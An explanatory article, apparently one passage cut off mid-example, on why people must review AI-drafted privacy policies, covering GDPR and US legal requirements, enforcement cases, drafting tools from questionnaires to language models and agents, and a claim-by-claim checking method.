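# Human oversight of AI-drafted privacy policies and compliance documents

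## What a privacy policy must say and who answers for it

A privacy policy, also called a privacy notice, is a public document in which an organisation explains what personal data it handles, why, who it shares the data with, and what rights people have. Personal data is any information about an identifiable person, including cookie identifiers and phone locations as well as names and home addresses. Most websites, apps and employers that handle such data publish a policy, usually because the law requires them to.

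The privacy policymaker is the person who prepares the policy and supplies or approves its content. This may be a lawyer or a data protection officer (an adviser whom some organisations must appoint to monitor compliance). In a small company it is often the founder or a programmer. Few of them could write the whole document from their own knowledge, because the marketing team knows which advertising firms receive customer data, the engineers know how long the servers keep logs, and a lawyer knows which rights the policy must mention. Many organisations therefore start with a drafting tool, which may be a questionnaire that fills in a template, a program that analyses an app's code, or a language model that writes the text. How much of the draft people need to check depends first on what the law requires the document to contain.

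A privacy policy is both a description and a commitment. When a shop writes "We delete your order history after two years", it tells customers how its systems work and makes a promise that a regulator can hold it to. That statement is false from the day of publication if the database has no deletion routine, and it becomes false if an engineer removes the routine a year later, even though nobody has changed the policy's wording.

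Pan, LaChance and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 290 research papers on privacy policies and similar documents and found that such mismatches between the documents and the software's behaviour are widespread. Only 32 of the papers dealt with how people or tools produce the documents, while 205 dealt with how to analyse them. Researchers therefore know much more about the faults in published policies than about how they arise.

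### What EU law requires

The most detailed general rules come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It applies to organisations established in the EU and to many outside it that offer goods or services to people there. It places most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how personal data are processed and is responsible for that processing.

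Article 12 of the EU's GDPR requires the controller to give the information in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form, in clear and plain language, and free of charge. The controller must take particular care when the reader is a child. Articles 13 and 14 set out what the information must include. Article 13 applies to data the controller collects directly from the person, and Article 14 applies to data it gets from elsewhere, such as a data broker or a public register.

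| What the controller must state | Data from the person | Data from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and contact details of the controller and of its EU representative, if it has one | 13(1)(a) | 14(1)(a) |
| Contact details of the data protection officer, if there is one | 13(1)(b) | 14(1)(b) |
| Purposes of the processing and its legal basis | 13(1)(c) | 14(1)(c) |
| The legitimate interests pursued, if these are the legal basis | 13(1)(d) | 14(2)(b) |
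| Categories of personal data | no such item | 14(1)(d) |
| Recipients, or categories of recipients | 13(1)(e) | 14(1)(e) |
| Transfers to countries outside the EU and the legal safeguards for them | 13(1)(f) | 14(1)(f) |
| Retention period, or the criteria that determine it | 13(2)(a) | 14(2)(a) |
| Rights of access, correction, erasure, restriction, objection and portability | 13(2)(b) | 14(2)(c) |
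| Right to withdraw consent, if the processing relies on consent | 13(2)(c) | 14(2)(d) |
| Right to complain to a supervisory authority | 13(2)(d) | 14(2)(e) |
| Whether law or contract obliges the person to supply the data, and what follows from a refusal | 13(2)(e) | no such item |
| Source of the data, and whether it was publicly accessible | no such item | 14(2)(f) |
| Automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, their logic and their consequences | 13(2)(f) | 14(2)(g) |

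Some rows require knowledge of the law, some require knowledge of the organisation, and several, such as the legal basis, require both. Article 6 lists six grounds for processing, including consent, the performance of a contract and the controller's legitimate interests. To choose the right one, the policy's writer has to know what the organisation does with the data and how the law classifies it. The choice also affects which other rows apply. For example, the right to withdraw consent belongs in the policy only where the processing relies on consent.

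The deadlines also differ, with Article 13 requiring the controller to inform the person when it obtains the data. Article 14 allows a reasonable period of at most one month, or less if the controller contacts the person or passes the data on before then. *The right to be informed (transparency) (Article 13 & 14 GDPR)*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, explains that the controller must tell people about a new purpose before it starts the new processing. The duties do not apply where the person already has the information, and Article 14 has some further exceptions, such as where informing everyone would take disproportionate effort.

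Article 5(2) of the GDPR makes the controller responsible for complying with the regulation's basic principles, including transparency, and requires it to be able to demonstrate that it complies. Article 24 adds that the controller must adopt technical and organisational measures to that end, in proportion to the risk, and keep them up to date. A regulator who asks why a policy gives a retention period of two years can expect evidence that someone established the figure. The fact that software suggested it does not show that it is true. Article 83 allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of Articles 12 to 14.

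In May 2025 the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million over transfers of European users' data to China, including €45 million for omissions in its privacy policy. The 2021 policy breached Article 13(1)(f) because it did not name China among the countries concerned or explain that staff there could remotely access data on servers in Singapore and the United States. TikTok said it would appeal.

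Lawmakers are revising the GDPR. On 21 October 2026 the EU's member states agreed a negotiating position on a package of amendments and announced it in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported a day later that the package was still a proposal heading into talks between the EU institutions. Until the institutions adopt it, the articles above apply as they stand.

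### Deception and state law in the United States

For most American businesses, the obligations come from federal consumer protection law, which penalises false statements, and from a growing number of state statutes, which prescribe what a policy must contain.

The federal rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. As the FTC (2016) later summarised it, a business deceives consumers when something it states, leaves out or does would probably mislead a reasonable person in their position, and the point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers do or decide about a product. The test does not require intent, so a company can deceive its customers even if it publishes a false sentence by mistake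 or because a tool produced it. The test covers omissions but has no checklist like the one in Article 13.

A settlement with the dating service OkCupid shows how the test applies to a policy. OkCupid told users that it would share their data only with service providers, business partners and affiliated companies, or after telling them and letting them opt out. The FTC alleged that it gave an unrelated company access to nearly three million user photos, along with location and other data, without any contractual limits on their use. The company had asked for the data because OkCupid's founders were investors in it. The parties filed the settlement on 30 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026). It bars OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas from misrepresenting their data practices but orders no payment, according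 to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*. The sharing clause was ordinary, and a lawyer could have read it many times without finding a fault. A scan of the app's code would probably have missed a transfer that began with a request to the founders. Only people who knew about that request could have caught the error.

State laws come closer to the European model, but the differences matter to anyone drafting for several jurisdictions. Xie, Ramakrishnan and Li, in *Evaluating Privacy Policies under Modern Privacy Laws At Scale*, compared the GDPR with nine state laws as they stood in January 2025 and identified 34 distinct clauses that at least one of them requires. All ten laws require a policy to state the purposes of collection and the categories of third parties that receive data. All nine state laws, but not the GDPR, also require it to list the categories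 of data that the business shares, sells or discloses. Only the GDPR requires a retention period in the policy itself. Most of the states, but not California or Utah, require an explanation of how to appeal when a business refuses a request. Only California requires the policy to explain how the business handles opt-out preference signals, which are browser settings that tell every site a person visits not to sell or share their data.

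The comparison took some judgment even for specialists. Three privacy experts read the statutes, and their initial agreement was high (0.88, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce), but they had to settle some points by discussion.

California has been the most active enforcer. Its main statute is the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), and the fullest official account of a deficient policy under it is the California Privacy Protection Agency's order of 26 September 2025, *In the Matter of Tractor Supply Company*. Tractor Supply, a retailer with more than 85 stores in the state, agreed to pay $1.35 million. Its policy should have listed the categories of data it had collected in the preceding 12 months, with their sources and purposes, and stated whether it had sold, shared or disclosed any and to whom. It should also have explained consumers' rights to know, delete, correct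 and limit, and how to use an opt-out signal. The agency found none of this in the policy, which the company had last updated in November 2021. The company's site had a "Do Not Sell My Personal Information" link, but the form behind it had no effect on the site's advertising trackers. The fine also covers faulty contracts and a deficient notice to job applicants, and the order does not divide it among the violations.

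The largest CCPA penalty to date is partly for an allegedly false statement in a privacy policy. The California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (8 May 2026) announces a $12.75 million settlement between General Motors and the state and four district attorneys, subject to court approval. They alleged that from 2020 to 2024 the company sold the names, locations and driving behaviour of hundreds of thousands of Californians to two data brokers, while stating in its privacy policy that it sold no driving or location data. General Motors had an internal compliance programme under which it was supposed to tell customers who might receive their data. The state also objected to the sales themselves and to the company keeping the data too long.

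### Vendors and tools do not take over the duty

California's privacy regulator holds businesses responsible for the consent banners, request forms and policy generators they buy, though some businesses assume that the supplier has taken care of the law. In *In the Matter of Todd Snyder, Inc* (2025), decided on 1 May 2025, the California Privacy Protection Agency fined a clothing retailer $345,178. The retailer had relied on its vendor's tools, but the agency's head of enforcement said that "the buck stops with the businesses that use them". The opt-out tool on the retailer's website had failed for 40 days from late 2023. *California Privacy Agency Continues Enforcement Spree with Todd Snyder Settlement*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, explains that the consent window disappeared before visitors could use it and that the website did not process opt-out signals from browsers. The National Law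 Review's *California Privacy Protection Agency Fines Retailer $345,000* (2025) lists the allegations, the first of which is that the company failed to oversee and properly configure its privacy portal.

The agency took the same position on 27 February 2026, when it fined PlayOn Sports $1.1 million. PlayOn had sent people who wanted to opt out to tools run by two advertising industry bodies. According to JD Supra's *CalPrivacy Fines PlayOn Sports $1.1M for CCPA Opt-Out and Notice Violations*, this did not meet the company's own obligation. PlayOn paid the fine even though it had begun to fix the problems before it knew of the investigation.

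Both cases concerned opt-out tools, not text from a language model, so they apply to drafting tools only by analogy, but the analogy is close. The CCPA requires the business to publish an accurate policy, as the GDPR requires the controller to, and neither law makes an exception for text generated by a supplier's product. A business may be able to recover money from the supplier under their contract, but the regulator still pursues the business. The Tractor Supply order also extends the duty to individuals. An officer or director must sign a certificate of compliance each year, and the company must identify, by position, whoever reviews its data contracts. Some laws go further and require a person to review certain AI output.

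### Four kinds of error

A reviewer needs different information to find each kind of mistake in these cases. A factual error misstates what the organisation does. A legal error misdescribes the law, cites the wrong provision or applies the wrong jurisdiction's rule. Either can be an error of commission, which appears in the text and which a reviewer can check against a source, or an error of omission, where the text leaves out something required and nothing on the page points to it. The policy sentences below are invented.

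| Error | Policy text | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Factual, commission | "We never share your location." | The app sends location data to an advertising network. |
| Factual, omission | "We share your data with our payment provider and our courier." | An analytics company also receives the data. |
| Legal, commission | "Article 17 of the GDPR lets you move your data to another provider." | Article 17 is the right to erasure; portability is in Article 20. |
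| Legal, omission | "You may ask us to show, correct or delete your data." | Under the GDPR the policy must also mention restriction, objection, portability and the right to complain. |

General Motors' statement about driving data belongs in the first row, TikTok's omission of China in the second, and the consumer rights missing from Tractor Supply's policy in the last. Some omissions are borderline, such as a missing retention period. It breaches a legal rule, and a lawyer with a checklist will notice it, but only someone who knows the systems can supply the period. It counts as factual here because the missing words would describe the organisation's practice.

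### How a language model produces policy text

A language model is a program that developers train on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It calculates a probability for each possible next token from the instruction and the text so far. The software selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the document is complete. Further training makes the output follow instructions and suit the people who rate it, but the model still produces text one token at a time. Suppose a draft for an online shop has reached the words "We keep your order records for". Continuations such as "as long as necessary" or "six years" will get high probabilities because many published policies continue that way. The shop's real deletion schedule does not affect the result unless someone puts it in the instruction or connects the model to the shop's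 records, and even then the output can differ from the records.

A model reliably reproduces grammar, tone and legal vocabulary, whether or not the sentence is true, because these are among the most regular features of its training text. Clumsy wording in an inexperienced colleague's draft is sometimes a sign that the writer was unsure, but an invented retention period in a generated draft reads exactly like a correct one. Pan and colleagues count hallucination, the generation of content without a basis in fact or in the source, among the unsolved problems of using language models even to analyse existing policies. They also found that many published policies, from which a model could learn, were wrong about the software they described.

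## Choosing a drafting method: questionnaires, code analysis or a language model

The drafting method determines which facts in a privacy policy come with evidence and which ones a reviewer still has to establish. For example, a shop's policy may state how long the shop keeps order records. In a questionnaire, a person types or selects the period. A code analysis program can find it only if the code it analyses includes the deletion routine. A language model fills in a common phrase unless someone supplies the shop's own retention schedule.

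Research gives organisations limited help in choosing a drafting method. Pan and colleagues found 32 papers on producing privacy documents. About half describe ways to summarise an existing policy for readers, and only nine describe ways to generate text from program code.

### Questionnaires and clause libraries

A questionnaire tool stores ready-made clauses and rules for matching them to a user's answers. The software selects the matching clauses, fills in the blanks and arranges the text under fixed headings. It cannot make up a clause, but it will include a false one if the user's answer is wrong.

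*Interactive GDPR-Compliant Privacy Policy Generation for Software Applications* (Sangaroonsilp, Dam and colleagues, 2024) describes one such tool, PPGen, in enough detail to trace a sentence from its origin to the finished policy. The team began with the published policies of ten online learning services, including Coursera, Udemy and Moodle. Other researchers had derived a catalogue of 56 types of information from the GDPR, such as the controller's identity or the right to erasure. The first author extracted by hand 1,081 clauses from the ten policies that matched the catalogue, which the team adjusted slightly along the way.

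Many of these clauses had the same meaning in different words. The researchers merged them and put a placeholder wherever the details varied. For example, 84 clauses about data collected directly from users became one sentence with a blank for when this happens. Merging loses information. Coursera's policy gave a box on the user's profile page as the way to withdraw consent, while Moodle's gave a menu option and an email address. The merged clause refers users to the instructions on the site, so a reviewer has to check that the site has them.

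PPGen has 167 questions in ten sections. The largest section, with 64 questions, covers people's rights. Users answer yes or no, give an open answer or select from a list, depending on the question, and each answer determines what they see next.

The storage questions are an example of how the software turns answers into text. Question 88 is "Does your system store personal data?" If the user answers no, the software skips to question 93. If the user answers yes, it moves to question 89, which lists nine criteria for keeping data, including that the account is still active, that the company must comply with legal obligations, and that it needs the records for tax and audits. The software saves the ticked criteria in a placeholder and moves to question 90, on whether the system stores data for any other purpose. A yes leads to question 91 and a no to question 92. When the user has finished,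 the software inserts the saved criteria into the template's section on storage and retention.

The GDPR allows criteria in place of a fixed retention period, so a policy built from these answers can satisfy the law. Its accuracy depends on the person who ticked the boxes. Someone who believes the shop deletes order records when a customer closes an account will tick the box for active accounts, and PPGen does not check that belief against the database.

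PPGen also contains 58 non-compliance clauses and 14 warnings. It prints a non-compliance clause where the answers lack something the researchers consider compulsory, and a warning where answers conflict or leave a point uncertain. Both appear in the draft policy, so the policymaker has to resolve each one before publication by finding the missing information, correcting an answer or changing what the organisation does.

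That takes legal knowledge, because these clauses can be wrong. The draft for Moodle included one stating that the system broke the GDPR by not telling affected users about a security breach within 72 hours. The 72-hour limit applies to notifying the supervisory authority. The organisation must tell affected people without undue delay, and in general only if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. Articles 13 and 14 do not require a privacy policy to describe breach procedures. A policymaker who accepted the clause would add a promise that the law does not require, and would then have to keep it.

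### The comparison on Moodle's policy

Sangaroonsilp and colleagues compared PPGen with the free plans of three commercial generators and with ChatGPT running GPT-3.5. They used each tool to produce a policy for Moodle, then scored the policies against 23 completeness criteria (items a policy must or should contain under given conditions) and a checklist of 39 topics that they compiled from public guidance. They also measured reading ease on the Flesch scale, where 100 is easiest and 60 is fairly easy for an average adult.

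| Policy for Moodle | Criteria met (of 23) | Topics covered (of 39) | Words | Reading ease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moodle's own | 15 | 34 | 2,475 | 45.5 |
| PPGen | 15 | 34 | 2,578 | 37.4 |
| Termly | 14 | 30 | 5,293 | 39.0 |
| TermsFeed | 5 | 22 | 2,450 | 37.4 |
| PrivacyPolicies | 5 | 22 | 2,449 | 37.3 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 6 | 20 | 592 | 19.3 |

The score of 15 out of 23 is better than it looks because six criteria did not apply to Moodle. The two failures both concerned its missing EU representative.

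ChatGPT first wrote a 399-word draft from a description of Moodle. The researchers then gave it Moodle's real policy and asked it to add the relevant details, which lengthened the draft to 592 words. The longer draft had two sentences on people's rights and left out portability and the right to complain to a supervisory authority. It also described indirect sources of personal data, although Moodle's policy states that the company collects data only from users. The researchers marked the criterion on indirect sources as satisfied but inconsistent with the original policy. A false statement can satisfy this kind of criterion because it tests only whether a statement is present.

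The comparison does not show how well current models would do. GPT-3.5 is obsolete, and the researchers gave it no list of required contents. A current model with the 23 criteria in its instructions would very probably cover more of them than GPT-3.5 did. One author built the clause library, answered the questions and rated the policies, and the co-authors reviewed the work. No legal expert took part, although lawyers had validated the criteria earlier.

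A larger problem is that the researchers took their facts about Moodle from its published policy and never examined its systems, so a high score means that a draft repeats what Moodle had already published. Moodle's policy was also one of the ten they used to build PPGen's library. They ran a second test on Brightspace, a learning platform outside the ten. PPGen's draft again matched the company's own policy on the completeness criteria and failed the same five, because the researcher had only the published policy to answer from. PPGen's drafts reflect what the person answering its questions knows, and PPGen marks some of the missing information.

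### Commercial generators in use

Many organisations use simpler questionnaires than PPGen's. *Is It a Trap?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues) examined ten online generators for mobile apps in May 2022 and compared their output with 46,472 policies from Google's app store. Up to 20.1% of those policies could have come from one of the ten. App Privacy Policy Generator, a free tool, accounted for 72.7% of the matches. It asks at most nine questions, none of them about Android's nine groups of sensitive permissions, such as camera and location. Termly's questionnaire has up to 155 questions and was one of only two that covered all nine groups.

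The researchers also invented three apps and had every generator write a policy for each one. They concluded that the generated policies did not fully comply with the GDPR, California's CCPA or Brazil's data protection law. The products may have improved since then. The short questionnaire is still a risk because, if it omits a topic, the draft has no blank for a reviewer to notice.

Nenadic and Rodriguez (2025) report more favourable results in *Automated Boilerplate*. They studied Swiss websites around the time of a 2023 change in Swiss privacy law and found that 18% of the policies on local sites named a generator. Using a generator was associated with compliance rates up to 15 percentage points higher. They measured compliance by having GPT-5 check each policy for seven items, after testing it on 120 human-annotated policies.

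The two findings are compatible because a generated policy can fall short of the full legal requirements and still be better than what a small firm would otherwise publish. The seven items were also the kind that a clause library supplies well. Four were mentions of people's rights, and none concerned retention, recipients or transfers abroad. The researchers did not check whether the policies were accurate. Firms that look for a generator may already care more about compliance, so the tool may not account for the whole difference.

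### Tracing data through program code

Code analysis starts from what the software does rather than what someone remembers about it. A tool reads the program, usually without running it, and looks for a source, a function that returns personal data such as the phone's last known location. It then follows the data through the variables and functions that handle it until it reaches a sink, a function that saves the data to a file or sends it over the internet. Programmers call this taint analysis because the tool marks the data as tainted and records everything the data touches.

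Jain, Ghanavati and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Generation of Accurate Privacy Captions From Android Source Code*, combined taint analysis with language models to write captions, which are short sentences describing what data an app uses, how and why. Their tool, PCapGen, works in three steps:

1. It traces the path of the data from source to sink.
2. It recovers the code of every function on that path from the compiled app, and a language model marks the statements that handle the data.
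3. A language model receives the code, the marked statements and a worked example, and writes the caption.

A policy drafted from code analysis can cover only the data flows that the analysis finds. Standard software follows data only to sinks (the functions where data ends up) on a prepared list, but an app may use the data in a function of its own that isn't on any list. PCapGen therefore treats every function within six calls of the source as a possible sink. The limit is six because most sinks in a sample of 50 apps were four or five calls away. In a later run on 500 apps, with 80 added sources of data other than location, PCapGen found usable paths for only ten of the 80. All ten concerned Wi-Fi, accounts or the network, and none concerned cameras, sensors or storage. A draft for an app that photographs its users could therefore fail to mention the photographs.

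Two privacy experts from the researchers' own laboratory compared PCapGen's captions with captions that GPT-4 had written from the code without the marked statements. Professional developers had already approved the GPT-4 captions. The experts preferred PCapGen's in 172 of 240 comparisons. When they rated captions separately, PCapGen's averaged 3.86 out of 5 for accuracy and GPT-4's averaged 3.63, a difference that could be due to chance. Tracing the path seems to help a model describe the code, but these ratings do not justify publishing captions without reading them first.

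An older tool from the same group, *PriGen* (Jain, Gupta and colleagues, 2023), used a translation model to describe one function at a time, which gave the model much less information. The researchers checked 50 samples and found the descriptions accurate and readable for functions of four or five lines, but vague and repetitive for longer ones. A single function can show that an app reads the user's location without showing where that data goes next.

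Even a complete trace of data through an app's code ends when the data leaves the phone. The code can show that the app sends the location to a company server, but not how long the server keeps it, whether a supplier receives a copy or which legal basis the company relies on. The purpose is uncertain too, since the same transmission could be for fraud prevention or advertising.

*Matcha* (Li, Cranor and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by having the developer confirm and complete what the analysis finds. Matcha is a plugin for the program in which developers write Android apps, and it produces the data safety label for Google's app store, a short standard form rather than a full policy. If an app sends users' search terms to a server, Matcha highlights the line of code that reads the terms and the line that transmits them. The developer adds a note to each with the type of data, why it is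 sent and what happens to it afterwards. For outside components, such as an advertising library, Matcha fills in what the supplier has published about its data use, and the developer deletes whatever does not apply.

Twelve developers tried the Matcha plugin on their own apps, and 11 of them produced a more accurate privacy label than they had with Google's web form. The plugin corrected errors caused by forgetting, misreading code and not knowing what outside libraries collect. But in preliminary tests, some developers rejected correct suggestions because they were overconfident or misunderstood what the plugin could do, and the researchers changed the design in response. Developers who review a draft can add information that isn't in the code, but they can also remove true statements.

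### Drafting with a language model

The simplest way to use a language model is to describe the organisation and ask for a policy. The model then has only that description and the patterns from its training to work from. Better instructions can fill some of the gaps. If the user pastes in the list of items from Article 13 of the GDPR, a capable model will write a passage for each one, but it still can't determine the organisation's retention period unless someone supplies it.

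A model can also interview the user before drafting. Serafim's *Privacy Policy Generator*, published on a website where developers share components, instructs a model to ask about the user's data practices and to recommend a formal risk assessment if the answers reveal health data, biometric data or large-scale profiling. It also requires a notice at the top of the draft advising review by a qualified lawyer. Unlike PPGen, such a model can follow up on an unexpected answer, but it has no fixed rules to guarantee that it covers every topic or always produces the same clause from the same answers. Sangaroonsilp and colleagues also tried the reverse, having ChatGPT answer PPGen's questions, and concluded that a person still had to check the answers.

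**Drafting from retrieved law.** Retrieval supplies a model with passages from a chosen collection of documents before it writes. *Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs* (2025) describes a tool that uses retrieval to answer readers' questions about a policy. The tool splits the policy into passages and converts each passage, along with the question, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then gives the model up to four passages whose similarity to the question is at least 0.5 (1 is the closest match) and instructs it to answer only from them. If the passages do not support an answer, the tool tells the reader so.

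For drafting, the collection would hold statutes and regulators' guidance, and the query would be a task such as "write the section on transfers outside the EU". This makes it easier to cite the right article, and a reviewer can compare the draft with the retrieved passage. The model can still make mistakes if the collection holds an outdated version of the law, or if the search misses an article that contains an exception. Retrieving the law also does not prevent factual errors about how a company handles data. For example, TikTok's drafters could not have learned from Article 13 that staff in China could open the data.

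**Drafting by agents.** An agent is a language model that can use software tools repeatedly, for example to search a code repository, open files or query a database, and that chooses each step based on what it has found. An agent with access to the shop's systems could find the routine that deletes orders after 24 months, write that period into the policy and cite the file. It could also read the supplier contracts to list the recipients.

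Researchers have built parts of such a system. *Generating Privacy Stories From Software Documentation* (2025) describes a method for extracting data types, actions and purposes from requirements and design documents. In *PriAgent*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used several agents to compare an Android app's code with its published policy. They used this comparison to audit an existing policy, but it could also support drafting.

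An agent can find only what the organisation has recorded and the agent has permission to open. It may miss that the routine that removes orders after 24 months no longer runs, or that the marketing team keeps a copy of the orders in a spreadsheet. If the written retention schedule gives three years and the code gives two, someone has to decide which is right and correct the other. Like a code scan, an agent would probably have missed OkCupid's transfer of user photos, unless it could read a message or contract recording the founders' decision.

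### What recent tests of language models cover

There appears to be no published test of how well a model from 2025 or 2026 drafts an organisation's full privacy policy. The closest is *Evaluating the Efficacy of Large Language Models* (2025), which tests privacy policies for visual data in homes. The best model, from the Qwen family, averaged 3.99 for appropriateness, and GPT-4o averaged 3.28. Writing a policy to suit a scene in a home is a much smaller task than writing one that must match a company's suppliers, databases and legal duties. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) covers newer models, but only for analysing existing policies.

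Evidence from other legal work suggests that language models can draft well but still invent content. In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India*, Hemrajani (2025) gave the same tasks in a consumer dispute to five models available in April 2024 and to a lawyer with one year's experience. Fifty law students rated the results without knowing that one set came from a person. The models often matched or beat the lawyer at drafting, but they frequently invented material in legal research. The students took Claude 3's draft for human work 61% of the time, exactly as often as the lawyer's. Current models may invent less, but a reviewer still can't tell from the quality of the writing whether a retention period in a privacy policy is real.

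### Matching the method to the organisation

For a small business with an ordinary website, a long questionnaire is usually a sensible start, provided the person who runs the systems answers the technical questions. The popular nine-question forms save time by leaving topics out. A company whose main product is an app benefits more from code analysis, since outside libraries may collect data without the developers' knowledge, but the company needs another source for what happens on its servers. An agent is most useful where contracts, code and retention schedules are already in good order. Where they are not, it can still reveal contradictions between them, which is useful even if nobody publishes the draft.

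These methods work well together. A language model can turn questionnaire answers and traced code paths into readable prose, as long as each sentence keeps a link to the answer, file or legal provision behind it. Without these links, a reviewer who reads "24 months" cannot tell whether the figure came from the deletion routine, a founder's memory or the model. Pan and colleagues found that existing generators have no standard format for such links, which makes it hard to establish which code justifies which statement. PriBOM, a shared inventory that several roles in a development team fill in, is one attempt to provide them.

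## Checking the draft against what the organisation does

A drafting tool cannot rule out factual errors if it has no access to the organisation's practices. Suppose two online shops give a tool the same description of their business, and neither mentions how long it keeps order records. One shop deletes them after two years and the other never deletes them. The tool has the same input both times, so its draft cannot reflect the difference. It could leave the period blank or ask for it, but the answer still has to come from a person or a record.

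### ChatGPT in the policymaker's place

Sangaroonsilp and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT could answer the questions a policymaker normally answers in PPGen, their questionnaire tool. They gave it Moodle's published privacy policy, then asked it the 107 questions that PPGen's rules selected, with small changes such as "Moodle" in place of "your system". ChatGPT answered 86 correctly (80.37%) and 21 wrongly, and the researchers describe two patterns among the wrong answers.

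ChatGPT sometimes substituted a related term for information missing from the policy. When the researchers asked whether Moodle had a controller's representative, it answered yes and pointed to the data protection officer, whose role is to advise on compliance. A representative is a person or company in the EU whom a controller based elsewhere appoints as a local contact for regulators and the public. Moodle is headquartered in Australia, and its policy named no representative. PPGen warns the policymaker about this gap, but ChatGPT's wrong answer would probably have suppressed the warning.

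In other cases ChatGPT treated similar procedures as identical. Three questions were about whether users send an email to see, correct or delete their data. Moodle did not require an email for any of these, but ChatGPT gave the same wrong answer each time and changed only the sentence that named the user's right.

The researchers concluded that ChatGPT could save policymakers time but that policymakers' active involvement "remains crucial". They also plan a version of PPGen that answers the questions without a policymaker, so they do not seem to think this involvement will always be necessary.

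The score alone is weak support for their conclusion because it comes from a single policy and the obsolete GPT-3.5. Newer models read policies much better. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* found that general-purpose models outperformed specialised tools at checking policies against regulations. Moran, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits*, had GPT-4o list the categories of personal data that policies declare. It scored between 0.91 and 0.94 in each of the EU's 24 official languages, where 1 would mean it missed no categories and listed none falsely. A current model might well answer all 107 questions correctly.

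Even that would only show that the model had read Moodle's policy accurately, because its answers were again checked against the published policy. An organisation drafting its first policy has no finished document for the model to read. The conclusion that people must stay involved therefore holds for any tool that lacks the facts, whatever its score on this test. Whether it also holds for a tool that can look the facts up remains open.

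### What 99% accuracy means over 107 answers

A policy is accurate only if every statement in it is correct. If each of the 107 answers is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are correct is *p*^107. The first row below uses ChatGPT's score for *p*, and the other rows use assumed values.

| Accuracy per answer | Expected wrong answers | Chance of no error |
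|---|---|---|
| 80.37% | 21 | practically zero |
| 99% | 1.07 | 34% |
| 99.9% | 0.11 | 90% |
| 99.95% | 0.05 | 95% |

If a tool gets 99 out of 100 answers right, about two-thirds of the policies it drafts would still contain at least one error. For 95% of its policies to be free of errors, it could make only one mistake in about 2,000 answers.

In practice, errors come in clusters. One misunderstanding about email produced three of ChatGPT's wrong answers, and in PPGen a wrong yes can lead to follow-up questions about something that does not exist. This makes an error-free policy more likely than the table suggests, but a faulty one will usually contain more errors. Suppose the answers fell into 36 groups of about three, each entirely right or entirely wrong. At 99% accuracy, the chance of no error would rise to about 70%, but a faulty draft would contain three or four wrong answers on average,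 compared with fewer than two if the answers were independent. A reviewer who finds one wrong answer should recheck the related ones.

The arithmetic also gives every error the same weight, although a wrong postcode does much less harm than a false denial that the company sells data.

### How often policies and software disagree

Researchers have compared many published policies with what software does, usually by running an app and recording the data it sends. Pan and colleagues counted 62 papers on mismatches between policies and software behaviour, most of them about mobile apps and only three about iPhone apps.

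*AVP-Inspect* (Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues, 2026) tested 324 apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset. Apple gives testing software no direct way to operate the headset, so the researchers built a Bluetooth device that imitates a mouse and keyboard. They ran each app for 20 minutes and compared the data it sent with its privacy policy, its app store label and a disclosure file that developers submit to Apple. Of the 247 apps that sent any data, 188 had at least one mismatch.

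The researchers could analyse the policies of 212 apps. They found 1,222 instances where an app sent data that its policy did not mention, and 278 where the policy attributed the collection to the wrong party, often the developer rather than an outside company. They found only 29 instances where the policy denied collection that took place. A reviewer who looks only for false sentences would miss most of these mismatches.

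Most of the unmentioned data went to outside companies whose components the developers had built into their apps, for example to measure usage or manage subscriptions. Only 9.1% of the omissions involved data collected by the developer's own company. The researchers contacted the developers of 119 apps and received ten replies. Four developers had relied on what the component's supplier published about its data use. A drafting tool that fills in the same supplier information, as the Matcha plugin does, can repeat any mistakes in it.

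Four developers also disputed how the researchers had classified the data. One argued that a token recording which advertisement led to a download was not a persistent device identifier. The counts depend on these classifications, so they are not counts of proven legal violations. However, a 20-minute test will miss some transmissions.

Moran and colleagues used a similar method on Android apps in Spain. GPT-4o listed the categories of data that each policy declared, and the researchers counted an omission whenever an app sent data from a category not on the list. They found at least one omission in 22.5% of 2,187 policies. The rate was 49.5% for public-sector apps and 15.1% for popular commercial ones. Most omissions concerned technical details such as the phone's model, and only 0.5% of policies omitted location. Each test lasted five minutes, and mistakes by GPT-4o would also affect the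 results.

An older, larger analysis found a higher rate. *Do Privacy Policies Match with the Logs?* (2026) cites PoliCheck, a tool whose developers studied 13,796 Android apps and found that up to 42.4% misrepresented or omitted some data flows. The rates are not directly comparable because the studies counted different kinds of data and tested different apps.

These studies show that the people responsible for an app often do not know all the data it sends, so a developer's answers to a questionnaire need checking as well as the draft. None of the studies compares policies written by people with policies written by language models, so they cannot show which are more accurate.

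### Checking the draft claim by claim

A reviewer who reads a draft from start to finish will tend to judge whether it sounds right. To find factual errors, the reviewer has to compare each statement with something outside the draft:

1. Split every sentence into single claims, each of which could be true or false on its own.
2. Attach evidence to each claim. This may be an entry in the data inventory (the organisation's record of what personal data it holds and where they go), a piece of code, a recording of network traffic, a contract, or a dated note of an interview with whoever runs the system.
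3. Mark each claim as supported, contradicted or without evidence.
4. Correct the text or the practice wherever the two disagree. Where there is no evidence, find some or remove the claim, unless the law requires the information, in which case someone has to establish it.

A draft privacy policy for an online shop might say, "We collect your name, address and order history to deliver your purchases, and we share them only with our courier. We keep order records for 24 months." These two sentences contain at least five claims.

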